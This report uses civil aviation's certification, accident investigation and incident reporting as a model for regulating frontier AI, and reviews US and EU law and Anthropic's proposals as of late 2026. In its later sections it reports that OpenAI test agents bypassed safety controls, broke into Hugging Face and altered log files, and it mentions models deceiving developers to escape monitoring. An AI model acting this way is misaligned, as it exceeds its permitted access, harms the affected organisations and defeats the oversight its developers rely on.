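# Aviation and other high-risk industries as models for regulating advanced AI

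## What the comparison with aviation claims and how it entered AI policy

Airliners, medicines, nuclear reactors and cars can all kill large numbers of people if someone designs or operates them badly. Governments regulate the safety of each, and the public continues to use them. Since 2023, politicians and the heads of AI companies have proposed regulating the most capable AI models in a similar way, with aviation as their most common example.

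The proposal depends on the historical claim that a dangerous technology can grow under strict regulation. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, went further in September 2026. She argued that civil aviation would never have grown without assurances about training and safeguards, because neither passengers nor crew would have boarded an aircraft, according to The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. On this view, the rules helped to create the market. Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, a US non-profit, applied the same reasoning to AI in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, saying that people adopt a new technology more willingly when they trust that someone is managing its risks. Neither gave figures for how much of aviation's growth came from trust and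 how much from cheaper and faster aircraft. Most of the policy proposals, however, need only the weaker claim that strict rules did not stop the industry from growing.

### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions and operating a computer. Because the most capable models keep changing, lawmakers need to define them by something measurable. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that most laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

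Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator accepts test evidence that it is safe. New aircraft designs and new drugs are regulated this way. Under liability, a company can sell without prior approval but must pay compensation if the product does harm, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make it careful. Liability requires little of the government, which does not have to know in advance which products are dangerous, but it works badly where one failure could cost more than the company owns. A country can combine the two, as happens with aircraft manufacturers. Transparency rules are a lighter option. They require a developer to publish its safety procedures and report serious incidents, but not to get permission before releasing a model.

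In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared AI to "high-risk, high-reward" industries. He chose cars, airplanes and drugs because they are essential to a modern economy and can kill many people when badly designed or operated. It matters just as much for regulation that customers cannot check these products themselves, as when an airline passenger cannot inspect a turbine blade. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has pointed to the same problem in AI. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he said that knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although businesses and governments already use them.

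People cite each of the regulated industries for a different purpose:

- Aviation is the example of strict certification and open accident investigation alongside mass travel.
- Drugs are the example of a maker having to prove safety before the first sale.
- Nuclear power is an example for both sides, as a hazard too large to leave to the operator and as an industry that regulation may have stunted.
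- Cars are the example of a mass-market product under lighter rules, since US manufacturers certify their own compliance and the regulator can order recalls afterwards.

### From the Senate hearings to Singapore

The comparison reached Congress on 16 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). The next witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, instead called AI a tool and asked Congress to regulate specific uses of it rather than the technology itself (Hendrix 2023).

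On 8 September, the subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, announced a framework for legislation. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) lists a licensing regime under an independent oversight body first. The framework also included liability, with a right for private citizens to sue. At a hearing four days later, Blumenthal answered colleagues who thought existing law was enough by arguing that laws on airline and drug safety had never removed the need for separate rules on medical devices and cars, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025).

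Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, took the analogy further at the same hearing. "Think about it like Boeing," he told the senators, according to KUOW's *Microsoft president asks Congress for AI regulation*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that a new plane is safe before Boeing can sell it to United Airlines. Smith also wanted the arrangements that surround certification, which PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI* listed as industry standards, national regulation and international coordination.

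These early proposals differed on what a licence would cover. Blumenthal spoke of licensing companies, Smith of licensing advanced models and high-risk uses, and Altman of controls on both development and release. The comparison with aviation does not settle the question, because the FAA separately approves aircraft designs, factories and airlines. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented, testifying that uncontrollable general AI was "science fiction, not reality" and that sector-specific laws already covered many uses of AI. Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but Congress passed none.

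President Biden adopted part of this approach by executive order that autumn, requiring developers of the largest models to share certain safety test results with the government. The Trump administration took office opposed to all of this. Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that its policy team objected to licensing regimes and most AI safety work as overly burdensome.

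In April 2026, Anthropic gave a restricted group of users access to a model called Mythos. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank report, attributes the administration's new concern to the model's reported ability to find, on its own, thousands of software vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker in) across the major operating systems. Engineers can check whether a reported vulnerability is real, so Mythos provided a different kind of evidence from the warnings of 2023, which were mostly forecasts. It also shifted the discussion from AI safety, which the administration distrusted, to national security.

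On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order on future models, which would go through a process so that they are "released to the wild after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Taken literally, this is a very strict form of approval regulation, since the Food and Drug Administration keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. Meanwhile, the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was signing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. According to Goldman, it had already completed more than 40 evaluations.

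Hassett's process never became a requirement. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, Trump withdrew an early version of the order amid worries about US competitiveness. On 2 June he signed a version that made participation voluntary. In his essay, published later that month, Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step and called for a binding regime modelled on the FAA, in which the government could block a model that failed external tests.

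The essay also explains why the call came in 2026 and not earlier. Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a law written too soon might have imposed pointless duties while missing the real danger. Anthropic had therefore supported transparency laws. Amodei took Mythos as proof that there was no longer a reason to wait. This argument is persuasive for cyberattacks, but he wrote only that the risks from biological weapons and loss of control may follow soon, so the case for testing for them in the same way still depends partly on prediction.

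By September the debate had moved on to whether AI development should slow down. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each disclosed that models had got into other organisations' computer systems during testing or by accident, and on 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Trump rejected the idea two days later, arguing that China could overtake the United States. Teo's statement appeared on LinkedIn on 17 September, during this debate. It described the thousands of standards that govern how companies build and service aircraft and how airports and airspace are managed, then said, "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI." The post argued for many layers of safeguards, built up while people adopt the technology, and did not ask for each model to pass a government test before release.

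One reader replied under the heading "AI Is Not an Airplane". *Amid global calls for AI slowdown, Minister Josephine Teo shares her take*, in The Independent Singapore, reports the objection that an aircraft operates within defined engineering limits, while an AI model's behaviour changes with its training and with the people who use it. Much of the later disagreement is about this point. Wong returned to aviation on 28 October, at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, but drew on a different part of it. He proposed a pilot scheme for countries to share reports of serious AI incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not).

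### The law in December 2026

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a frontier model. The existing rules are of three kinds.

At the federal level, Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructed security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. It made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can choose whether to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) rules out interpreting any of this as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the ability to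 help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself make a model "covered". The government has other powers over AI companies, and on 12 June it used an export-control directive to cut off non-US citizens from Mythos and another Anthropic model, Claude Fable.

Three states have gone further than the federal government. California and New York enacted frontier AI laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess their models for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. According to CSIS, developers generally have 15 days to report an incident in California and Illinois and 72 hours in New York, but 24 hours in all three states if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Illinois also requires outside audits. Legislators in California and New York tried to require them too but dropped the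 idea, in New York after fierce opposition.

The California and New York laws have narrow coverage. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. CSIS counted three models above the compute threshold in May 2026, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Trump has tried since December 2025 to override state AI laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of the main attempts has been a statute.

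The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models begin at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European AI Office can add smaller models that it considers a systemic risk. Developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act allows them to do the evaluations themselves, although a voluntary code of practice provides for outside evaluators in many cases.

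Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents and access to a model, require corrective measures, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This last power is closer to grounding an aircraft already in service than to certifying a new one. The Act's separate requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI were also due to take effect in August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in July moved them to December 2027 and, for some systems, to 2028.

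American law may change soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats won by Democrats in the November 2026 elections. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. The new Congress will convene in January 2027 with several frontier AI bills to consider, including one that would require independent audits. But Trump can veto any bill it passes, and Democrats can't override a veto without Republican votes.

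### Four positions

Amodei and Smith favor approval, under which a frontier model would have to pass safety tests before release and the government could block one that failed. Others would instead copy aviation's incident reporting and continuous oversight. Wong proposes incident reporting for AI, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that regulators supervise companies rather than each model. Opponents of the comparison, such as Montgomery and Dally, regard AI as a general tool whose particular uses can be governed by existing or sector-specific law, and they expect licensing to slow innovation. The last group considers aviation too lenient a model. Its best-known proposal, described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), is a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to oversee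 it.

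## How civil aviation is regulated, from aircraft design to accident investigation

The design approval that Brad Smith described to the Senate is one of several that the FAA gives. The FAA also approves the factory that builds an airliner, each aircraft that leaves the factory, and the pilots, mechanics and airlines that fly and maintain it. It can order changes to aircraft already in service, and a different agency investigates crashes. Most countries have a similar system because they follow common standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency.

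Boeing's 787, a long-haul airliner that entered service in 2011, went through every stage of regulation. It is a useful example because the approval of its batteries depended on an assumption that turned out to be wrong.

### Approving the design

Boeing applied for approval of the 787 in March 2003 and received it more than eight years later. The FAA has different rules for different kinds of aircraft, and the 787 is in the "transport" category. The FAA's *Transport Airplanes* defines this category to include any multi-engine airplane with more than 19 seats or a maximum takeoff weight above 19,000 pounds. The design has to meet the rules in force when the company applies. To stop manufacturers from relying on old rules indefinitely, the FAA keeps an application in this category open for only five years, unless the company shows that it needs longer.

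The company is applying for a type certificate, the FAA's finding that a design meets the safety rules. The FAA issues it once per design. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the whole process, including factory approval, into seven phases, with separate duties for the manufacturer and the agency in each.

Early on, the FAA establishes the certification basis, the list of rules that the design has to meet. Most of these rules already exist, but if the design has a feature they do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. In 2007, for example, it issued special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries Boeing wanted to use, which store more energy than older types but can overheat and catch fire. A manufacturer can also ask for an exemption, or argue that an unusual feature provides the safety a rule is meant to ensure even though it does not follow the rule's wording.

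This step is much harder when most of the design is new, as with electric aircraft. By March 2026, the FAA had not issued a type certificate for any manned electric aircraft and was assessing them case by case, according to *Electric Aircraft* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. People in the industry told the GAO that the FAA had too few specialists in electric propulsion and that the process was not standardised enough. The FAA is considering dedicated standards for electric aircraft that take off vertically.

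The manufacturer then writes certification plans, which explain how it will show that the design meets each rule. It can use tests, calculations, inspections or simulations. The FAA reviews the plans in advance, so both sides know what will count as a pass.

During testing, FAA inspectors check that the prototypes match the drawings, because testing a prototype that differs from them would prove little about the design. The structure must hold for at least three seconds under one and a half times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. The manufacturer must show that everyone on a full aircraft can get out within 90 seconds using half the exits. After the manufacturer's own test flights, the FAA authorises and oversees the official ones.

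The FAA issued the 787's type certificate in August 2011. A manufacturer needs approval to change a certified design. The FAA's type certification manual, *Order 8110.4C* (2005), distinguishes between minor and major changes. A manufacturer can also certify a new model as a change to an old one, as Boeing has done repeatedly with the 737, whose original certificate dates from 1967.

### From the design to a passenger flight

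A type certificate covers only the design. To mass-produce the aircraft, the manufacturer needs a production certificate. FAA staff audit the factory, its quality controls and its supervision of suppliers to judge whether the company can build the same aircraft repeatedly. Each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in a safe condition.

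The FAA also licenses people. An airline captain needs an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying, and a further qualification for each type of large aircraft. Mechanics and the schools that train them also need certificates. GAO's *High School Aviation Maintenance Programs* (2026) reports that there are more than 200 of these schools. Before an airline starts flying, it has to satisfy the FAA that its managers, manuals, training and maintenance are good enough, and inspectors keep checking afterwards.

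In aviation, one company usually designs and builds the aircraft and another operates it, whereas the developer of a frontier model often does all three.

### Delegation

The FAA delegates most of the checking to authorised employees of a manufacturer or to outside bodies, who make safety findings on its behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general dates delegation to organisations to 1956 (DOT OIG, 2015). The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) brought the various arrangements into a single programme. An old GAO estimate, reported in AVweb's *FAA Doesnt Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*, put the delegated share of certification work on new aircraft and parts at more than 90 percent.

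A manufacturer with this authority sets up a separate unit of its own staff. The company pays the unit's members, but they answer to the FAA when they do delegated work, as the law firm Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization* explains. For example, if the company's engineers calculate that a hydraulic pump meets a rule, a member of the unit reviews the calculation and decides whether the pump complies, which an FAA engineer would otherwise do. The FAA then reviews the unit's data and assesses its work, and only the FAA can issue the type certificate.

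The arrangement saves the FAA from having to employ thousands more engineers, and the manufacturer's staff know the aircraft best. The obvious risk is that they will go easy on their employer. The FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes several controls on this:

- The FAA grants the authority only if it needs the help and can supervise the company, so even a qualified company has no right to it.
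- Members of the unit take training on interference, such as pressure from a manager to approve something, and must report it.
- FAA teams audit the company and watch members of the unit at work.
- The authority comes up for renewal every two to five years, and the FAA can end it at any time.

Congress added another control after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Since January 2022, the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members* has required the FAA to approve new members of these units at companies that design aircraft. The FAA has also expanded delegation, most recently to the certification of pilots and other aviation workers.

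### Failure-rate targets

Test flights can show that an aircraft handles well, but they can't show that it will almost never have a fatal fault, because such faults are too rare to appear in a test programme. The FAA relies mainly on section 25.1309 of its regulations to address such faults in an airliner's systems and equipment. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) contains the current version of that section.

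Under this section, the worse the effects of a failure would be, the less likely the failure must be. The FAA's accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the highest probability of failure per flight hour that the rules allow for each level of severity.

| Severity | Effect of the failure | Term in the rules | Target per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | Probable | About 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) |
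| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) |

A failure with no effect on safety, such as a broken entertainment screen, has no target. Manufacturers do not have to calculate a figure for minor failures, because ordinary industry practice is good enough.

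The figure of one in a billion comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in the design of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They concluded that the risk from all of Concorde's systems together should be below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Adding up every possible hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share of the risk, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA has kept the numbers because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

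Engineers calculate such a low rate from the reliability of individual parts, known from tests and past use, and from how the parts depend on each other. Nobody can measure the rate in advance, because a single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

Suppose that an aircraft has two flight-control channels and needs at least one of them to stay in the air. Each fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both during a one-hour flight is:

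10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

This is ten times better than the target, although neither channel is especially reliable. Now suppose that 1 percent of the failures hit both channels at once, perhaps because they share a power supply. These shared failures alone occur at a rate of:

0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷

The result is now a hundred times worse than the target. Making each channel twice as reliable would only halve the result. To meet the target, the engineers would have to cut the shared failures from one in 100 to about one in 10,000.

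The rules would not allow this design even then. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA also treats several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. Its examples of shared causes include fires, leaking fluids, a sensor that supplies several systems, and mistakes in design or maintenance.

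Hidden failures also undermine the calculation. If the second channel is a backup that can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, it will be out of order about 0.5 percent of the time. The rate of losing both channels is then about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, fifty times the target. The FAA acknowledged that, until 2024, its regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with a hidden failure that could combine with another to cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now eliminate such failures as far as is practical. If two failures would be enough to cause a catastrophe and one could be hidden, the probability that the hidden one is already present must be no more than 1 in 1,000. For a part that fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, this means checking it at least every 100 hours.

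The FAA treats the numbers as an aid to judgement, so a calculation that meets the target is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The agency considers it unfeasible to put a probability on pilot error, so manufacturers must instead show that the crew would notice a warning and have time to act on it. The analysis includes outside events such as lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage. A similar analysis of an AI model would therefore leave out deliberate misuse, one of the main dangers people want AI regulation to address.

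### Software

Software does not wear out, so it has no failure rate in the sense that a pump does. If a program contains an error, it will go wrong whenever the conditions that trigger the error occur, and testing may never have created those conditions. The FAA accepts that testing a complex system exhaustively may be impossible, because nobody can identify every state the system could be in, or impractical, because it would take too many tests.

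Manufacturers use development assurance for aircraft software, which means controlling and documenting how they write and check it. The usual standard is DO-178C, from the US standards body RTCA, which the FAA accepts in *AC 20-115D*. DO-178C lists objectives for each stage of the work, activities that can meet them, and the evidence the developer needs to keep.

The more a software failure could endanger the aircraft, the stricter the process has to be. Level A covers software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure, B a hazardous one, C a major one and D a minor one. Level E covers software with no effect on safety. *DO-178C Guidance*, from the testing-tool vendor Rapita Systems, summarises how many objectives each level has and how many need an independent check.

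The testing requirements show how the levels differ. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision in the program come out both ways. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program lets the engines reverse their thrust only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, the tests must show that each of these two conditions can by itself change whether the program allows reverse thrust.

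Tables of the levels often print 10⁻⁹ beside level A, which is misleading because that figure is the target for the aircraft's system, and nobody has measured the failure rate of the software. Level A means that the developers worked very carefully, which should leave few serious errors. This care does not help much if the requirements were wrong, because the program will still follow them. A second computer running the same program does not help either, since both will make the same mistake at the same time.

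### Orders to aircraft in service

In January 2013, a battery caught fire on a Boeing 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after a battery overheated. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Deborah Hersman, then head of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), pointed out that the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours.

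The FAA responded with an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying aircraft of a type already in service. It can issue one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. A typical directive gives airlines a deadline for inspecting or replacing a part, and the FAA usually asks for comments on a draft first. When the danger is urgent, the agency can skip the comments. It grounded all American 787s on the day of the emergency landing, and regulators in other countries did the same. Flights resumed in late April, after Boeing redesigned the battery and enclosed it in a steel box vented to the outside.

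Directives work because the FAA can trace the affected aircraft and because flying one that does not comply is illegal. Every airliner is on a national register, and airlines keep detailed maintenance records.

### Accident investigation

The NTSB investigates accidents independently of the FAA. In 1975 Congress separated it completely from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, so it is free to criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer and the airline. It determines the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone or order repairs. The FAA has to reply to the recommendations but can decline to follow them.

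Annex 13 to ICAO's founding treaty sets the international rules for accident investigations. Under these rules, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally leads, and the countries where the aircraft was designed, built, registered and operated can send representatives. In the United States, the manufacturer and the airline contribute experts to the investigation, but the NTSB does not let their lawyers take part. Nobody can use the board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Companies and crews can still face separate lawsuits and prosecution.

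After the 787 fires, the NTSB criticised the FAA as well as Boeing. According to AVweb, it found that poor FAA guidance and oversight had led to a critical safety test being left out of the battery's certification. In 2014 the NTSB recommended that the FAA give its engineers written guidance on new technology, to ensure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments. The FAA included this guidance with its revised rule in 2024.

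The same rule dealt with two recommendations that the NTSB made in 1999. They followed a 1994 accident near Pittsburgh, in which a Boeing 737 crashed because its rudder moved the wrong way, killing 132 people. The FAA ordered a new rudder control system for existing 737s in 2002, but it did not change the general rule for future designs until 2024, 25 years after the recommendations.

### Near misses

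Investigators can also learn from accidents that almost happened. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The pilots told their company, but NASA (2021) notes there was no way to pass the information on to other airlines.

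This led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which started in April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use it to report near misses and other hazards in confidence. According to NASA's *CALLBACK*, the FAA pays for the system but NASA runs it. NASA's analysts remove identifying details and send warnings to whoever can deal with the problem. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* reports that the FAA gave the job to NASA because it recognised that people would not trust a system run by the agency that punishes them.

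Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, the agency cannot use a safety report to take action against the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns about a violation in another way, such as from radar, it can put the violation on the pilot's record, but it waives the fine or suspension under a policy quoted in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. To qualify for the waiver, the pilot must have sent a report within ten days, not have broken the rule deliberately and have had no violations in the previous five years.

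NASA expected its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to receive more than 100,000 reports in 2023, 52 percent more than in 2020, and considered this a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. But air traffic had also recovered from the pandemic, which may explain part of the increase. Since reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not show how common a problem is.

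### Safety management and shared data

Airlines must also look for hazards themselves. A safety management system is an organisation's continuing, documented process for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. An airline that wants to fly to a mountain airport, for example, would list what could go wrong, introduce extra training or weather limits, and monitor the landings to see whether these were enough. The FAA checks that the process works but does not approve each decision. US airlines have needed such a system since 2018. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the requirement to charter and commuter operators, air tour companies and manufacturers.

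One airline might see a rare problem only once, so companies also combine their data. The main forum for this has been the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which dates from 1997. Its members include airlines, manufacturers, unions, the FAA and NASA, with the NTSB as an observer. They choose the most important risks, decide by consensus how to reduce them and carry out the measures voluntarily. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, the aviation researcher James Higgins writes that the members decided early on not to compete on safety.

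Much of the data comes from ordinary flights. If the recordings show that aircraft often approach a certain runway too fast or poorly aligned, the airlines can respond before there is an accident. By 2016, the airlines that shared data through the FAA's programme accounted for 99 percent of US commercial airline operations, according to the US car safety regulator, which was studying what it could learn from aviation (NHTSA, 2016).

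The team originally aimed to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80 percent in ten years. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the risk fell 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, although this does not show how much of the drop was due to the team. Its work has since moved to a broader group, the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, according to SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*.

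The system is not entirely voluntary in practice. FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks identified by the team and through the shared data. If an airline hasn't, they can inspect it more often.

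## The case for approving AI models before release, as aircraft are

Amodei and others who want the government to approve frontier models before release argue that the dangers are no longer hypothetical. Their main example is Mythos. A second came in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, ten House members from both parties cited the incident in a letter to House leaders. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* reports that they pointed to an independent review, which found that hundreds of agents had coordinated, bypassed safety controls and altered log files. OpenAI did not notice for a week. The members concluded that the country could not rely on companies to evaluate themselves.

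The incident shows that a developer can lose track of its own models. A test before release might not have helped, because the agents were running inside OpenAI, where a rule about public release would not have applied. Some supporters of approval therefore want the regulator to step in before a company even trains a model.

Supporters also argue that disclosure cannot stop a dangerous release. Under a law that requires only transparency, a developer could accurately report that its new model helps people make biological weapons and release it the same day. Amodei regards the transparency laws as a first stage, meant to produce the evidence for binding rules. Anthropic did more than the law required when it restricted access to Mythos. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) acknowledged that "good actors" had worked with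 the government after Mythos, but argued that nobody could trust every developer to do the same.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving AI models, opens with a precedent from drug regulation. In 1937, the drug company S.E. Massengill checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and smell, but not for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. No AI model is known to have caused deaths on that scale, and supporters of pre-release approval are asking Congress to act before one does.

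Approval is expensive for regulators because they have to examine every product in detail. *Certified Safe* argues that this is manageable for AI because so few companies can afford to build the most capable models. In 2024, training one cost more than $100 million. The developers also follow much the same steps, from design to training, testing and release, so a regulator could use one procedure for all of them. One approval could cover every copy of a model, just as a type certificate covers every aircraft of the same design.

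*Certified Safe* adds that a regulator with the power to order recalls already controls releases in practice. This overstates the power, because a recall comes after people have started using a model, and by then someone may have misused or copied it. The related argument that the US government already blocks some models, but without published rules, has better support. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the Trump administration for "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The best-known case is the export-control directive of June 2026 against Anthropic's models. An approval law would at least tell developers in advance what they had to show.

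### Anthropic's framework

Amodei's essay came with a legislative proposal, the Advanced AI Framework. In it, Anthropic (2026) proposes duties for any company that meets two conditions:

- It develops AI models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The compute figure is the same as the EU's. A company above both thresholds would have to test its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up any of the other three. It would publish the results when it released a model materially more capable than its earlier ones, and a report on its overall risks every six months.

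The company would also have to report serious incidents to a government agency within 15 days of discovering them. Such incidents include the theft of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Hugging Face break-in might well have counted as a serious incident.

Each company would have to hire at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law taking effect. The evaluator would test the company's models, including the most capable ones, review the company's unredacted reports on their risks, and publish its own conclusions. Anthropic accepts that there is not yet a mature group of organisations able to do this.

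Anthropic is least definite about how the government should block a model, and offers a range of options. In the main one, an agency would read the published reports and could act if it found one of four violations:

- The company had not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or independent enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
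- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found that its models, even with their safeguards, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four areas.

The agency could then seek a fine or stop the company from releasing further models until it corrected the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

This is much weaker than aircraft certification, despite Amodei's comparison with the FAA. Boeing could not deliver a 787 until the FAA had issued a type certificate. Under the framework, a developer would not have to apply for anything. It would publish its test results when it released the model, and the evaluator would review the company's latest risk report, which might be several months old. A dangerous model could therefore be in use before anyone outside the company had finished examining it.

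One of Anthropic's suggested safeguards, "cabined discretion", would weaken the agency further. It would let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. If government scientists found that a model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, but the company and its evaluator had both judged the risk acceptable, the agency could act only if it showed that the evaluator was unqualified, biased or short of time or access. By contrast, the FAA can refuse a certificate because its own engineers are not satisfied.

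Anthropic proposes these limits to prevent political abuse. An official with broad powers could punish a company for its politics and call it a safety measure. Anthropic has reason to worry, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026. But the same limits would stop an honest agency from correcting an evaluator's mistake.

### The bills in Congress

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

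Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The FAA, by contrast, grounded the 787 without a court order on the day of the second battery failure.

The draft restricts the government more than the framework did. Under the framework, going to court was only one option, and the risk had to be significant but did not have to be imminent. It would be especially hard to prove that a biological attack was imminent, because a model might give someone the necessary knowledge months before they used it. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the harm levels resemble those in California's SB 53. California uses them to define the risks developers must assess, while the draft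 would use them to limit when the government can step in.

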